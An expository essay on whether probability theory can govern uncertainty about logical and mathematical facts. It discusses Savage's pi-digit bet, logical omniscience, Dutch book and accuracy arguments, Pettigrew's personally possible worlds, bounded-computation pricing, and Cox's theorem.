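# Probability theory as a foundation for reasoning about logical uncertainty

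## What is logical uncertainty, and what does probability theory assume about logic?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from information one already has. For example, a student who knows how to multiply may not yet have worked out 7,919 times 6,841, and a programmer who has read an entire program may be unable to tell what it will print. Both have the facts about the world that they need, but lack the time or computing power to draw the conclusion. People who do mathematics also hold opinions of varying strength about statements they have not proved, and it is natural to write these opinions as credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. Probability theory is the usual theory of credences, but it is less clear whether it can govern these ones, because its standard form gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including those nobody has noticed.

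The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known statement of the difficulty in 1967. He had helped to build the theory of personal probability, in which a probability measures how strongly a person believes something. Savage imagined someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, this person would "have to compute that digit, though this would really be wasteful" if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether one could amend the theory to allow for this cost, or whether the attempt would end in paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that the same problem affects anyone who has not worked out all the logical consequences of what they know.

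One ticket pays $10 if a coin, already tossed and hidden under a cup, shows heads. Another pays $10 if the googolth digit of pi (the digit in position 10¹⁰⁰) is odd. Most people would price both tickets at about $5, since each question already has a definite answer that the buyer does not know. Someone has to lift the cup to learn how the coin landed, but a long enough calculation would reveal the digit without any further observation, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. The standard theory allows a price of $5 for the coin ticket but rules out $5 for the pi ticket, which must be valued at either $10 or nothing.

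Yet $5 looks like the sensible price. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of artificial agents, makes the same judgement in its announcement *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*. It says that a good reasoner who has observed, but not proved, that the digits of pi tend to be uniformly distributed should assign a probability of roughly 10% to this digit being a 7.

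### Probabilities for events and for sentences

Most textbooks still use the axioms that the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. They start from a set Ω of possible states, exactly one of which is actual, and a family of events, each of them a set of states. A probability P gives every event a number such that:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A;
- P(Ω) = 1;
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) when A and B have no state in common, and likewise for an infinite sequence of events no two of which overlap.

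The philosopher Rudolf Carnap attached probabilities to sentences instead of events. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026) explains that the two approaches correspond because a sentence describes an event. Haim Gaifman later extended the sentence version to first-order logic, which has the words "every" and "some" and can therefore express arithmetic.

For sentences one has to name the theory against which the probabilities answer. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers, with room for extra vocabulary about the world. For any theory T, their two axioms come to this:

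- if T proves A, then P(A) = 1;
- if T proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Credences that obey these rules, and lie between 0 and 1, are coherent relative to T.

A few lines of algebra bring out how much this involves. A logical truth is provable in every theory, so its probability is 1. (For events, a logical truth holds in every state, so its event is Ω.) Next, A and not-A exclude each other, and T proves "A or not-A", so P(A) + P(not-A) = 1. It follows that any sentence T refutes has probability 0. Now suppose T proves that A implies B. Then A and not-B exclude each other, and

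P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B).

If A implies B, then A and not-B are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, which means P(A) ≤ P(B). If B also implies A, then P(A) = P(B). Peano arithmetic proves both "2 + 2 = 4" and the sentence that correctly names the googolth digit of pi. The two sentences are therefore equivalent relative to Peano arithmetic, and a coherent person is equally sure of both.

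Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience. A logically omniscient person is certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of what they accept. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits Jaakko Hintikka with identifying the problem in a 1962 book, and considers three forms of it: an "omniscience rule", closure under equivalence and closure under implication. These match the three results just derived, about logical truths, equivalent sentences and consequences. The probabilistic version is milder in one respect than the version for all-or-nothing belief, because a person may coherently give 0.99 to each of a hundred premises and a probability close to zero to a conclusion that needs all of them. This does not help Savage's bettor, whose premises are the rules of arithmetic, because the bettor is certain of them.

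The probability axioms can be stated for a different logic, but they still require certainty about that logic's theorems. The axioms involve logic only through the word "proves", so *Paracomplete Probabilities* (2025) states them for an arbitrary logic, and changing the logic yields a different class of probability functions. Brian Weatherson had earlier defended probabilities built on intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not-A" is not a general law. According to *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, one of his reasons was that they give a more flexible framework for credences understood as dispositions to bet. This flexibility does not allow uncertainty about the digits of pi, because calculating a digit also counts as a proof in intuitionistic logic.

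Replacing PA with a weaker theory doesn't let a bettor who accepts elementary arithmetic coherently give 0.5 to "the googolth digit of pi is odd". Relative to pure logic, where "plus" and "times" could mean anything, the sentence is neither provable nor refutable, and a credence of 0.5 is coherent. But a short list of axioms about addition and multiplication is enough to calculate the digit. Let R be the conjunction of those axioms, and let D be the sentence that gives the correct digit. Pure logic proves that R implies D, so by the rule for consequences, a bettor with credence 0.9 in R has to give at least 0.9 to D, and one who is certain of R has to be certain of D.

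Coherence relative to PA allows intermediate credences for sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such sentences exist. Oddly, this lets the bettor doubt sentences that no proof in PA can settle, but requires certainty whenever a proof exists, even one too long for anyone to write down.

### Why no state is left to carry the doubt

The same result may be easier to see in terms of states. For the coin, let Ω contain two states, heads and tails, with probability 0.5 each. Pi begins 3.141592, so its sixth decimal is 2 in both states. The event "the sixth decimal is 2" is therefore the whole of Ω and has probability 1, and the event "the sixth decimal is 7" is empty and has probability 0.

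Adding more states doesn't make the bettor uncertain about the decimal. States can differ in the weather, the result of an election, or what the bettor's pocket calculator displays, but the decimal is 2 in all of them. If the calculator displays a 7 in some state, it is wrong in that state. The bettor is uncertain about the coin because they spread their credence over states in which it lies differently. To be uncertain about the decimal in the same way, they would need at least one state in which pi has a different decimal, and no such state is logically possible.

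Starting with sentences instead of states doesn't help either. Mercier and colleagues use Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 lemma that a probability on sentences that obeys axioms of this kind corresponds to a measure on models. A model is a mathematical structure in which each sentence is either true or false. P(A) is then the measure of the set of models where A is true. If A is a theorem, this set contains every model.

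Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, restated Savage's challenge as the question of how to represent uncertainty so that one can learn something merely by thinking or computing. In probability theory, one usually learns by conditioning, which means replacing the credence in A with P(A and E)/P(E) after learning E. If E is a logical truth, P(E) is 1 and P(A and E) equals P(A), so the credence in A doesn't change. Under this rule, a bettor who spends a month computing digits ends with the credences he began with. One of the existing replies that Seidenfeld and colleagues list loosens the requirements on the family of events, so that an agent with credences in some events need not have a credence in every logical combination of them.

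### Does a credence in a falsehood make everything probable?

A short argument seems to show that any such repair is hopeless. *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, presents it using the googolth digit. The digit is either odd or even, and logic rules out the other parity. Let Q be the sentence that asserts the wrong parity. The bettor has credence 0.5 in Q. A contradiction implies every sentence, so Q implies that the bettor will win $1 billion. By the rule for consequences, the bettor should therefore assign winning a probability of at least 0.5 and pay up to $500 million for the ticket.

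The bettor has no way to take the crucial step. "Q" is a label for whichever parity is wrong, and he does not know which that is. He does know that the digit is not both odd and even. Everything follows from "odd and even", but his credence in that conjunction is 0, so it lends support to nothing. The argument needs a conditional such as "if the digit is odd, I win $1 billion", and here it helps to look at the numbers. For any A and B the axioms give

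P(B) ≥ P(A) + P(if A then B) − 1,

where "if A then B" means "not-A, or B". A bettor who sees no connection between pi and his fortune gives the conditional a credence of about 0.5, which is just his credence that the digit is even. The lower bound on winning the money is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The sum comes out the same with "even" in place of "odd". To get the $500 million he would have to raise one of the conditionals to 1 on the ground that its antecedent is contradictory, and anyone who can do that has worked out the parity and no longer gives the wrong one 0.5.

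A variant appears in *foundations of probability*, a discussion on the same forum, which claims that giving some probability to a wrong answer is logically equivalent to giving probability to 0 = 1. One commenter objected that acts of assigning probabilities cannot be logically equivalent, and suspected the argument of relying on the controversial doctrine that all false mathematical propositions are equivalent. The argument can do without that doctrine, because every sentence refutable in PA is provably equivalent, relative to PA, to 0 = 1. If equivalent sentences must get equal credence, the wrong answer then gets credence 0.

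So intermediate credences do conflict with the full set of rules, but the argument doesn't show that we should give up the credences rather than the full set of rules. A person who applies the rules only to implications he has already worked out can give 0 to "0 = 1" and 0.5 to "odd" without having to believe in the billion. It is harder to say whether he is following a theory of rational credence or is only being consistent about the things he has noticed.

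### A foundation and an inference method

Statisticians approximate probabilities every day because exact calculations are out of reach in most large models. Treating the bettor's 0.5 as one more such approximation, and logical uncertainty as an engineering problem, confuses an inference method with a foundation. An inference method computes or approximates credences, while a foundation explains what those credences are, which constraints they must meet, and why.

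The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls Kolmogorov's system the orthodoxy, but notes that mass, length and volume also satisfy his axioms when suitably rescaled. A foundation for reasoning must therefore also explain why a person's degrees of belief should satisfy them. The entry adds that several leading interpretations of probability violate at least one of the axioms and are still called interpretations of probability, so giving up an axiom does not by itself disqualify a theory of logical uncertainty as a theory of probability.

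Approximation methods need a target distribution to approximate. A sampling method draws states at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and counts how often an event occurs. For an event with probability near one half, 10,000 independent draws typically give an error of about half a percentage point. A variational method replaces an unwieldy distribution with the nearest member of a simpler family. If sampling is used on the sixth decimal of pi, every draw gives 2, so the estimated probability that the digit is 2 equals 1 from the first draw. For the googolth digit, sampling stalls because checking whether the event occurs in even one sampled state requires computing the digit.

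Being closer to the coherent credence also doesn't show that someone reasoned better. Suppose the googolth digit of pi is a 3. The coherent credence that it is a 7 is then 0, so a person who said 0 on a whim was closer than a careful reasoner who studied the statistics of pi and said 0.1. A more accurate method would only bring the agent closer to an answer it could have reached by finishing the calculation.

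If credences must be coherent relative to PA, a randomised test cannot yield a credence strictly between 0 and 1 that a particular number is prime. For every odd composite number, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers are "witnesses", meaning that a certain procedure run with any one of them shows the number to be composite. A composite number therefore passes 50 randomly chosen trials with probability at most 4⁻⁵⁰, and cryptographers routinely rely on numbers that pass such tests. But 4⁻⁵⁰ is a probability about the random choice of trials, which is an empirical matter like a coin toss, and not a credence that the number is prime. Getting that credence from Bayes's theorem requires a prior credence, which coherence relative to PA has already fixed at 0 or 1.

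Savage's bettor has to decide how much to pay for the ticket without knowing the digit. A defender of the standard theory can still say that coherence is an ideal for reasoners without limits, and that the rest of us should come as close to it as we can. This is a fair description of the ideal, but the bettor already knows that an unlimited reasoner would know the digit, and that doesn't tell him what to pay.

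### Why designers of artificial agents took up the question

In their 2015 paper *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe a logically uncertain reasoner as one that can know a programming language and a program without knowing what the program outputs. They illustrate the idea with a box that takes in a ball and, through complex machinery, drops it from one of two chutes. A reasoner may not know which machine is in the box. Soares and Fallenstein call this environmental uncertainty, and they consider probability theory a powerful tool for handling it. Another reasoner may have the machine's full plans and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will come out of. This is logical uncertainty, and standard probability theory leaves no room for it because it assumes that a reasoner with the full plans knows the answer.

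Soares and Fallenstein held that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, and that no satisfactory theory of it existed in 2015. Logical uncertainty is so common partly because it arises in weighing ordinary evidence. According to LessWrong, a Bayesian who weighs a hypothesis against an observation needs the probability of the observation given the hypothesis, which requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. If the hypothesis is a large simulation, nobody knows what it implies until somebody has run it. The assumption of omniscience therefore affects empirical reasoning as well as mathematics.

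Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists logical uncertainty as one of four topics in the design of highly reliable agents, along with realistic world-models, decision theory and reasoning about more capable successors. An agent that considers changing its own program, for example, has to judge what the new program would do before running it. The case for a theory of logical uncertainty does not depend on AI systems being built on logic. In a document published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher thought it almost certain that practical advanced systems would not be logic-based, but expected any artificial general intelligence to face problems that require managing uncertainty under severe limits on deduction. The researcher hoped that a theory would make it easier to design systems whose reasoning people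 can understand in a principled way. This forecast of the theory's usefulness could be correct even if no working system ever computes the credences that the theory describes.

### The commitments in question

To take probability theory as the foundation for credences about logic is to take on several commitments, some of which a critic can reject while keeping the others:

- A rational agent is certain of every logical truth, however long its proof.
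- Arguments from betting, from accuracy or from the consistency of reasoning show that rational credences must obey the axioms.
- The possibilities over which an agent spreads its credence are all logically consistent.
- The credences are computable, which Mercier and colleagues treat as the gold standard of accessibility.
- The probability that something has a property is the limit of the probabilities that one of the first n named things has it (the Gaifman condition).
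- An agent learns by conditioning, including when what it learns is a proof.
- Each credence is a single number, which the models in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* need not assume.

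## Do betting and accuracy arguments require certainty about logical truths?

Philosophers usually defend the probability axioms with either a betting argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, or an accuracy argument, which James Joyce published in 1998. Both conclude that anyone whose credences break the axioms could have done better in every possibility. If this holds for logical truths too, then $5 is the wrong price for the pi ticket, even if it looks sensible.

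### The Dutch book theorem

The betting argument ties credences to prices. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, puts the link this way: someone with credence p in a sentence X should pay any amount below $pS for a ticket that pays $S if X is true and nothing if X is false. The stake S can be negative, in which case the person is selling the ticket. So a person with credence 0.6 in rain should buy a $10 ticket on rain for a cent less than $6, and sell one for a cent more. (From here on the cent makes no difference.)

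Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that a hidden coin shows heads and also 0.6 that it shows tails. A bookmaker sells them two tickets for $6 each, one that pays $10 if the coin shows heads and one that pays $10 if it shows tails. They spend $12 and get $10 back, so they lose $2 either way. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from them for $8 in total and collect $10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book, and the person can avoid one only if the two credences add up to 1.

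De Finetti's theorem covers any finite set of sentences. Let W be the set of possibilities, and let v_w(X) be 1 if X is true in possibility w and 0 if it is false. No Dutch book exists against the credences c exactly when they are a weighted average of these truth values,

c(X) = Σ λ_w v_w(X),

where the weights λ_w are at least 0, add up to 1, and are the same for every sentence X.

Credences that are a weighted average of the truth values in each possibility can't lead to a sure loss. If someone trades tickets on X₁ to Xₙ with stakes S₁ to Sₙ at prices set by their credences, their gain in w is Σ Sⱼ(v_w(Xⱼ) − c(Xⱼ)). The average of these gains over all the possibilities, using the weights λ_w, is 0 because the average of v_w(Xⱼ) is c(Xⱼ), so the gains can't all be negative. Conversely, if the credences are not such an average, a hyperplane separates them from all the averages, and its normal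 vector gives the stakes with which a bookmaker can guarantee that the person loses.

De Finetti also proved that if W contains exactly the logically possible worlds, the weighted averages are exactly the credences that obey the axioms. This is where logical truths come in. Pettigrew describes a first-year student who has just learned the method of truth tables and now meets Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if … then". Say that her credence in it is 0.6. A bookmaker pays her $6 for a $10 ticket on the law. The law is true in all four rows of its truth table, so she has to pay out $10 and loses $4 in every one of them. (At a credence of 0.99 she would lose only 10 cents, which is the idea behind measures of how incoherent someone is.)

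### Which possibilities count

The student hasn't filled in the table yet, so for all she knows, the last column contains an F, in which case she keeps the $6. If W includes such a possibility, she loses $4 in some possibilities and gains $6 in others. Her credence of 0.6 is then a weighted average of 1 and 0, and by de Finetti's theorem no Dutch book exists against her.

The theorem doesn't specify W, so the argument needs a separate reason for choosing one set of possibilities. Pettigrew tries several. If only the actual world counts, anyone who lost a bet on a coin toss was irrational to make it, which confuses bad luck with bad reasoning. Counting every metaphysically possible world is better but still too strict. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so they have the same teachers in every such world. Yet a person who never heard that Carmichael changed his name could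 reasonably bet that only one of them was a protégé of the activist Ella Baker. That person faces a certain loss but has no way to know it. Pettigrew thinks the student is in the same position, because she has not reasoned long enough to exclude the worlds in which Peirce's law fails.

The idea goes back to Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), which proposed judging a person's credences by the worlds that are possible for that person. In Pettigrew's version, a world is personally possible for someone until their experience, reasoning or other mental activity has ruled it out. Such a world may be logically impossible, like one where the axioms of arithmetic are true and there are only finitely many primes. When the student writes the fourth T in her table, she rules out the last world in which Peirce's law is false. From then on, a credence of 0.6 in the law would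 lead to a loss of $4 in every world she still considers possible, so the Dutch book argument applies to her.

### The accuracy argument

Not everyone bets, and a person might refuse a bet for reasons that have nothing to do with their credences. Pettigrew presents Dutch book arguments without endorsing them. Joyce leaves money out of his argument and judges credences by how far they are from the truth. A common measure is squared error: a credence c receives a penalty of (1 − c)² if the sentence is true and c² if it is false, and the penalties for different sentences are added together.

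The person with credence 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails gets a score of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 however the coin lands. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a lower score, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, either way. The second pair is therefore closer to the truth in every possibility, so it accuracy-dominates the first.

The choice of inaccuracy measure matters. If we used the plain distance between credence and truth value, someone with credence 0.6 in rain would expect an error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 if they kept it, but only 0.4 if they moved to 1, so they would have a reason to become certain without any new evidence. Under squared error, the expected score of a credence x is 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4x², which is lowest at x = 0.6. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if a person with any credence expects to do better by keeping it than by moving to another. Pettigrew's version of the argument covers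 every continuous, strictly proper score.

In all four rows of the truth table, the student's credence of 0.6 in Peirce's law gets a penalty of 0.16 and a credence of 1 gets 0, so 1 dominates 0.6. If we add a world in which the law is false, the penalties there are 0.36 for 0.6 and 1 for 1. Raising her credence now reduces the penalty in the original four worlds but increases it in the new one, and no credence dominates 0.6. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that, for any set W, the undominated credences are the same weighted averages that escape Dutch books. The accuracy argument therefore gives no independent support for certainty about logic.

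Sinan Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, dismisses the accuracy argument for a simpler reason. He holds that rationality differs from accuracy, and even from provable accuracy. It is not rational for someone who knows of no proof of Fermat's last theorem to believe it, even though it is true and provable. The theorem's truth is guaranteed, but that guarantee gives no guidance to someone who has never seen the proof. This also answers the possible reply that dominance concerns guaranteed accuracy, not accuracy that depends on luck.

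### Which axioms survive

Pettigrew repeats both arguments with personally possible worlds and gets the same norm from each. This norm, which he calls Personal Probabilism, says that a person's credences should be a weighted average of the truth values in the worlds that are personally possible for them. In his example, C is the disjunction "A or B", but the person may not have noticed this. Their credences in A and B are 0.4 and 0.3. The table shows what happens to their credence in C as they work out more of the logic.

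| What the person has worked out | Remaining truth values of A, B, C | Constraint on credences | Permitted credence in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection between the sentences | All eight combinations | None | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| C is "A or B" | TTT, TFT, FTT, FFF | C is at least as probable as A and as B, and at most as probable as their sum | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| A and B exclude each other | TFT, FTT, FFF | C equals A plus B | 0.7 |

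At the start the person may even be less confident of the disjunction than of A, but by the end they have to obey the ordinary addition rule.

Everyone's credences must still lie between 0 and 1, because an average of zeros and ones cannot fall outside that range. A person must be certain of the logical truths they have established, and the addition rule applies where they have recognised one sentence as the disjunction of two mutually exclusive sentences. They may give different credences to equivalent sentences until they notice the equivalence. Even P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 depends on recognising the second sentence as the negation of the first.

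The weights λ_w are still an ordinary probability distribution, with personally possible worlds as the states in Ω. Hacking and Pettigrew can therefore keep probability theory as the foundation and change only what Ω contains. Personal Probabilism applies to one moment at a time, so Pettigrew needs a further rule for how credences should change when someone learns some logic.

### Does the new norm require anything?

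Dogramaci doubts that norms of this kind constrain anyone. He argues against a closely related view of Robbie Williams's, in which the relevant worlds are those that might be actual according to the person. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of one half, snow one half, and "rain or snow" three quarters. These probabilities appear to violate the addition rule for exclusive events, but we can always say that, for this person, it might both rain and snow. Nothing prevents us from redescribing every apparent violation in this way, so Dogramaci concludes that nobody ever violates the norm.

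Pettigrew accepts that there is no sentence that everybody must be certain of, but it doesn't follow that there is one person who may doubt every sentence. Pettigrew has taught logic many times and has repeatedly derived (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p), where ¬ means "not". He has ruled out every world where it is false, so he should be certain of it. If a mental malfunction left him with a credence of 0.5, he would violate the norm. This can happen because ruling out a world and setting a credence are separate processes.

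The reply succeeds if there is a fact about which worlds a person has ruled out, independent of their final credences. Pettigrew sketches a possible account, on which a reliable mental process arrives at a set of worlds and so rules out the others, but he says his theory does not depend on it. Dogramaci had asked for this sort of independent constraint. Without one, Personal Probabilism specifies how credences should fit the remaining worlds but implies little about any actual person.

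People must rule out worlds by applying logical laws one instance at a time. Otherwise, they would again have to be logically omniscient. Some systems of propositional logic derive every tautology from a few axiom patterns by modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". If learning the patterns and the rule excluded every world that violates them, all the tautologies would be true in every remaining world, and anyone who had learned the patterns and the rule would have to be certain of every tautology. In Pettigrew's treatment of the law of excluded middle, for example, someone who has learned the law must also know that a sentence Y has the form "X or not-X" to exclude the worlds where Y is false.

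Dogramaci prefers to tie the axioms to knowledge, which he takes to be Hacking's original proposal. His two main norms are:

- if you have considered p, and are in a position to know it, your credence in p should be 1;
- if you have considered p and q, and are in a position to know that they are not both true, your credence in "p or q" should be the sum of your credences in p and in q.

The norms also apply to things a person ought to have considered. A person is "in a position to know" what follows by a simple step, but not a remote theorem for which they have no proof. Dogramaci adds dynamic norms, which govern reasoning itself. For example, someone who considers the evidence that puts them in a position to know p must become certain of p on the basis of that evidence. He regards the dynamic norms as more basic, since a person could arrive at the right credences through bizarre, irrational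 reasoning.

Both theories leave little room for doubt about a proof that one has checked. A mathematician who has carefully read a long and correct proof may well be in a position to know the theorem, and Dogramaci's norm then sets her credence at 1. Pettigrew's norm does the same once she has ruled out the worlds in which the theorem is false. Yet many careful people would stop at 0.99 and ask a colleague to read the proof too, because they know that proofs can contain errors. Dogramaci mentions that Andrew Wiles's first public proof of Fermat's last theorem contained one.

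### What the bookmaker has to know

To exploit someone with credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails, a bookmaker needs to know only that a coin shows exactly one side, which the bettor also knows. But suppose a bettor has credence 0.5 in "the googolth digit of pi is odd" and will buy or sell the pi ticket at about $5. The bookmaker profits by buying the ticket if the digit is odd and selling it if the digit is even, so he has to calculate the digit to know which to do. A bookmaker who has looked under the cup at the coin can also make money from someone with credence 0.5 in heads, but we don't conclude that this credence was irrational.

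Defenders of the standard argument can say that the losing bet exists whether or not anyone can find it. They can also point out that the losing coin bet varies from state to state, while the same bet on the digit loses in every logically possible world. But the bettor can't use this difference until he has done the calculation. It matters to his rationality only if we have already decided to judge him by the logically possible worlds, which is the point in dispute.

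A bet also needs somebody to settle it. A completed truth table settles a bet on Peirce's law. A calculation would settle the bet on the googolth digit, but with known methods it would take longer than anyone could wait. Some arithmetical sentences may never be settled even in principle. Gödel discussed the claim that, for every n, at least one digit of pi between the nth and the n²th is not zero. If the claim is false, a long enough search will find a counterexample. If it is true but has no proof, the search never ends, and someone who bet on the claim never collects.

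Bets that are never settled weaken the Dutch book argument for the addition rule itself. Suppose a bettor has credence 0.3 in a sentence A and 0.4 in not-A. In the usual Dutch book, the bookmaker buys a $10 ticket on each from the bettor, for $7 in total, and collects $10 when one of them wins. If nobody ever proves or refutes A, the bookmaker collects nothing and the bettor keeps the $7. The price a bettor accepts for a real ticket on A therefore reflects confidence that someone will prove A, and the credences that A is provable and that it is refutable can reasonably add up to less than 1. The accuracy argument avoids this problem because it requires each sentence to be true or false in each world, but doesn't require anyone to find out which.

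### Fair prices under limited computation

In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017), Andrew MacFie keeps the betting interpretation and builds the bettor's limits into the theory. MacFie considers only problems that some algorithm can always decide, because otherwise some bets have no defined outcome. MacFie also has to assess whole classes of questions, because the best answer to a single question is its truth value, and a rule with that value written in beforehand could give it without any reasoning.

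MacFie therefore studies rules that assign a fair betting price to every question in a class. Comparing them requires knowing how often each question comes up and how much computing time is available. Among the rules that stay within the time limit, the best is the one with the lowest average on a strictly proper score. MacFie averages over questions because, under a worst-case standard, the best rule would assign 0.5 to everything unless the problem could be solved exactly.

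About 1 in 230 of the numbers with 100 digits is prime. A bettor with no time to examine a number could price a ticket that pays if the number is prime at 1/230 of its payout. If he has time to look at the last digit, he can do better, because a prime of this size must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. He lowers his average error by assigning 0 to numbers with other endings and about 1/92 to the rest. Each of these numbers has probability 0 or 1 of being prime relative to PA, but in MacFie's model 1/92 can still be the right price because it is the best one the bettor has time to work out.

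The model doesn't take the probability axioms as premises, but coherence improves the score where it takes little computation to achieve. Suppose a rule gives 0.6 to a sentence and 0.6 to its negation, and that both come up equally often. As with the coin, their combined squared error is 0.52, and a rule that checks for the word "not" and gives 0.5 to each lowers it to 0.50. That check takes hardly any time. Recognising that two sentences are equivalent may require a proof far longer than the time limit allows, and then even the best available rule may give them different numbers. This agrees well with the axioms that survive in Pettigrew's theory, although here a computing budget, rather than the set of personally possible worlds, determines which constraints hold.

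One weakness is that the same question belongs to many classes. A question about the googolth digit of pi is both a question about the digits of pi and an arithmetical question that fits on one line, and the best rule for one class may give a different price from the best rule for the other. MacFie lists the choice of class among the reasons why such prices may always be partly subjective.

MacFie puts limits on the bookmaker too. In a financial version of the model, a seller quotes a price for every asset in a large family and a buyer decides how much of each to buy or sell short. The prices allow arbitrage only if some buyer within the computing limit never loses overall on questions of any given length, and makes a profit at infinitely many lengths. A profit that only an unlimited calculator could find doesn't count against the seller. (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues had used markets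 of bounded traders in their theory of logical induction a year earlier.)

Sellers can lose money even to buyers with bounded computing power. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some choice of truth values for its variables. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. MacFie cites a 2007 result that if a seller prices SAT questions in polynomial time, some buyer who also runs in polynomial time can make more than a fixed profit at infinitely many question lengths, unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and most computer scientists believe it is false.

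The buyer in this result may use more time than the seller, provided it is still polynomial, and may lose money at other lengths. The result therefore falls short of strict arbitrage, and MacFie says it is unclear whether sellers can avoid strict arbitrage. But the result counts against treating every loss to a better calculator as a sign of irrationality. If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time method of pricing SAT questions would be irrational by that standard.

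### Omniscience as an ideal

Many philosophers think ideal rationality requires logical omniscience, even though they accept that no human could achieve it. In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, Declan Smithies (2015) defends an "Asymmetry Thesis", which holds that rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about empirical matters. Richard Foley had objected that empirical omniscience is just as much an ideal, yet nobody thinks it is irrational to fall short of it.

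Smithies answers with an example from David Christensen. Kelly knows that a grizzly cub is near her and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but she never connects the two facts. Cherry also knows that the cubs mean danger, but not that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has made a mistake in reasoning. Christensen argues that removing all mistakes like Kelly's would lead, in the limit, to logical omniscience, while no similar process leads to omniscience about the empirical world.

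Smithies explains the asymmetry by where justification comes from. Experience justifies empirical beliefs, and it can mislead a perfectly rational person. Logical truths, he argues, supply their own justification, whether or not they seem true to anybody. Everyone therefore has conclusive justification for every logical truth, including those they have never thought about, and anyone who is less than certain falls short of the ideal. Smithies grants that our ordinary standards allow for human limits, but he argues that rationality can require things we are unable to do. For example, patients with Capgras delusion may be unable to give up the belief that an impostor has replaced their spouse, but the belief is still irrational.

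Dogramaci replies that "ideal" can mean two things. A theory may ignore real limits, as physicists ignore friction, which makes it easier to work with but gives no reason to believe its odd consequences. Or the ideal may be a person who always follows every norm of rationality, and Smithies uses the word in this second sense. Such a person could still have a finite memory and think at a finite speed. They would need unlimited powers only if some norm of rationality required people to calculate faster, and Dogramaci doesn't believe there is one.

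Dogramaci explains Kelly's mistake by appeal to her interests. Gilbert Harman had pointed out that people should not clutter their minds with pointless consequences of what they believe, such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". On Dogramaci's view, we may draw such conclusions, but we have to draw one only if we are interested in the matter, or ought to be, and it is a simple or recognised consequence of what we know. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and she could have worked that out in one step. Dogramaci leaves open whether we have justification for believing every logical truth. Justification might permit a belief without requiring it, and he finds no argument in Smithies for moving from permission to requirement.

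This works well for theorems that nobody cares about, but Savage's bettor has money on the digit. Dogramaci can still excuse him for being uncertain now, since the digit is not a simple consequence of anything he knows. But each step of the calculation is simple, and someone who wants the answer has some reason to take the next step. The bettor also needs to know whether the whole calculation is worth starting.

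Pettigrew answers this with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, which states that free information never makes a later decision worse in expectation. Suppose a ticket costs $4 and pays $10 if the digit is odd, and the bettor's credence in "odd" is 0.5. If he buys the ticket at once, he expects to gain $1. If he calculates the digit first, he has an even chance of finding that it is odd and gaining $6, and otherwise he keeps his money, so he expects to gain $3. The calculation is therefore worth $2. Pettigrew adds that a person should pay for information, logical or empirical, whenever it costs less than the improvement it is expected to bring. This lets Pettigrew criticise people who neglect easy reasoning without requiring anyone to be omniscient.

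An agent that could calculate instantly and at no cost would have reason to work out every logical truth. A version of the theorem for accuracy shows that this holds even when no decision depends on the answer. If the agent also had unlimited storage, it would not need to worry about clutter. The agent might still have to pay to look under the cup, so it need not know every empirical fact. Pettigrew arrives at Smithies's asymmetry for agents without limits, but he derives it from the cost of finding out. The calculation would cost Savage's bettor far more than $2, so he should buy the ticket without knowing the digit.

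## Does Cox's theorem show that uncertainty about logical facts must be probability?

Betting and accuracy arguments judge credences across a set of possibilities, so what they require about logical truths depends on which possibilities the set includes. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox instead listed a few requirements for any sensible way of grading how plausible statements are. He argued that every system that meets them is probability theory, perhaps on a different scale. His argument doesn't use bets, penalties for inaccuracy or long-run frequencies.

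Another physicist, Edwin Jaynes, based his approach to statistics on this result. In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (2003) asks the reader to design an imaginary robot that reasons about uncertain statements, using rules we would want a rational person to follow. In his view, the rules of probability extend deductive logic to questions that the premises leave open. The approach looks well suited to mathematics. Jaynes took many of his ideas from George Pólya, who had studied how mathematicians use examples and analogies to guess at theorems and found that even pure mathematicians reason this way most of the time.

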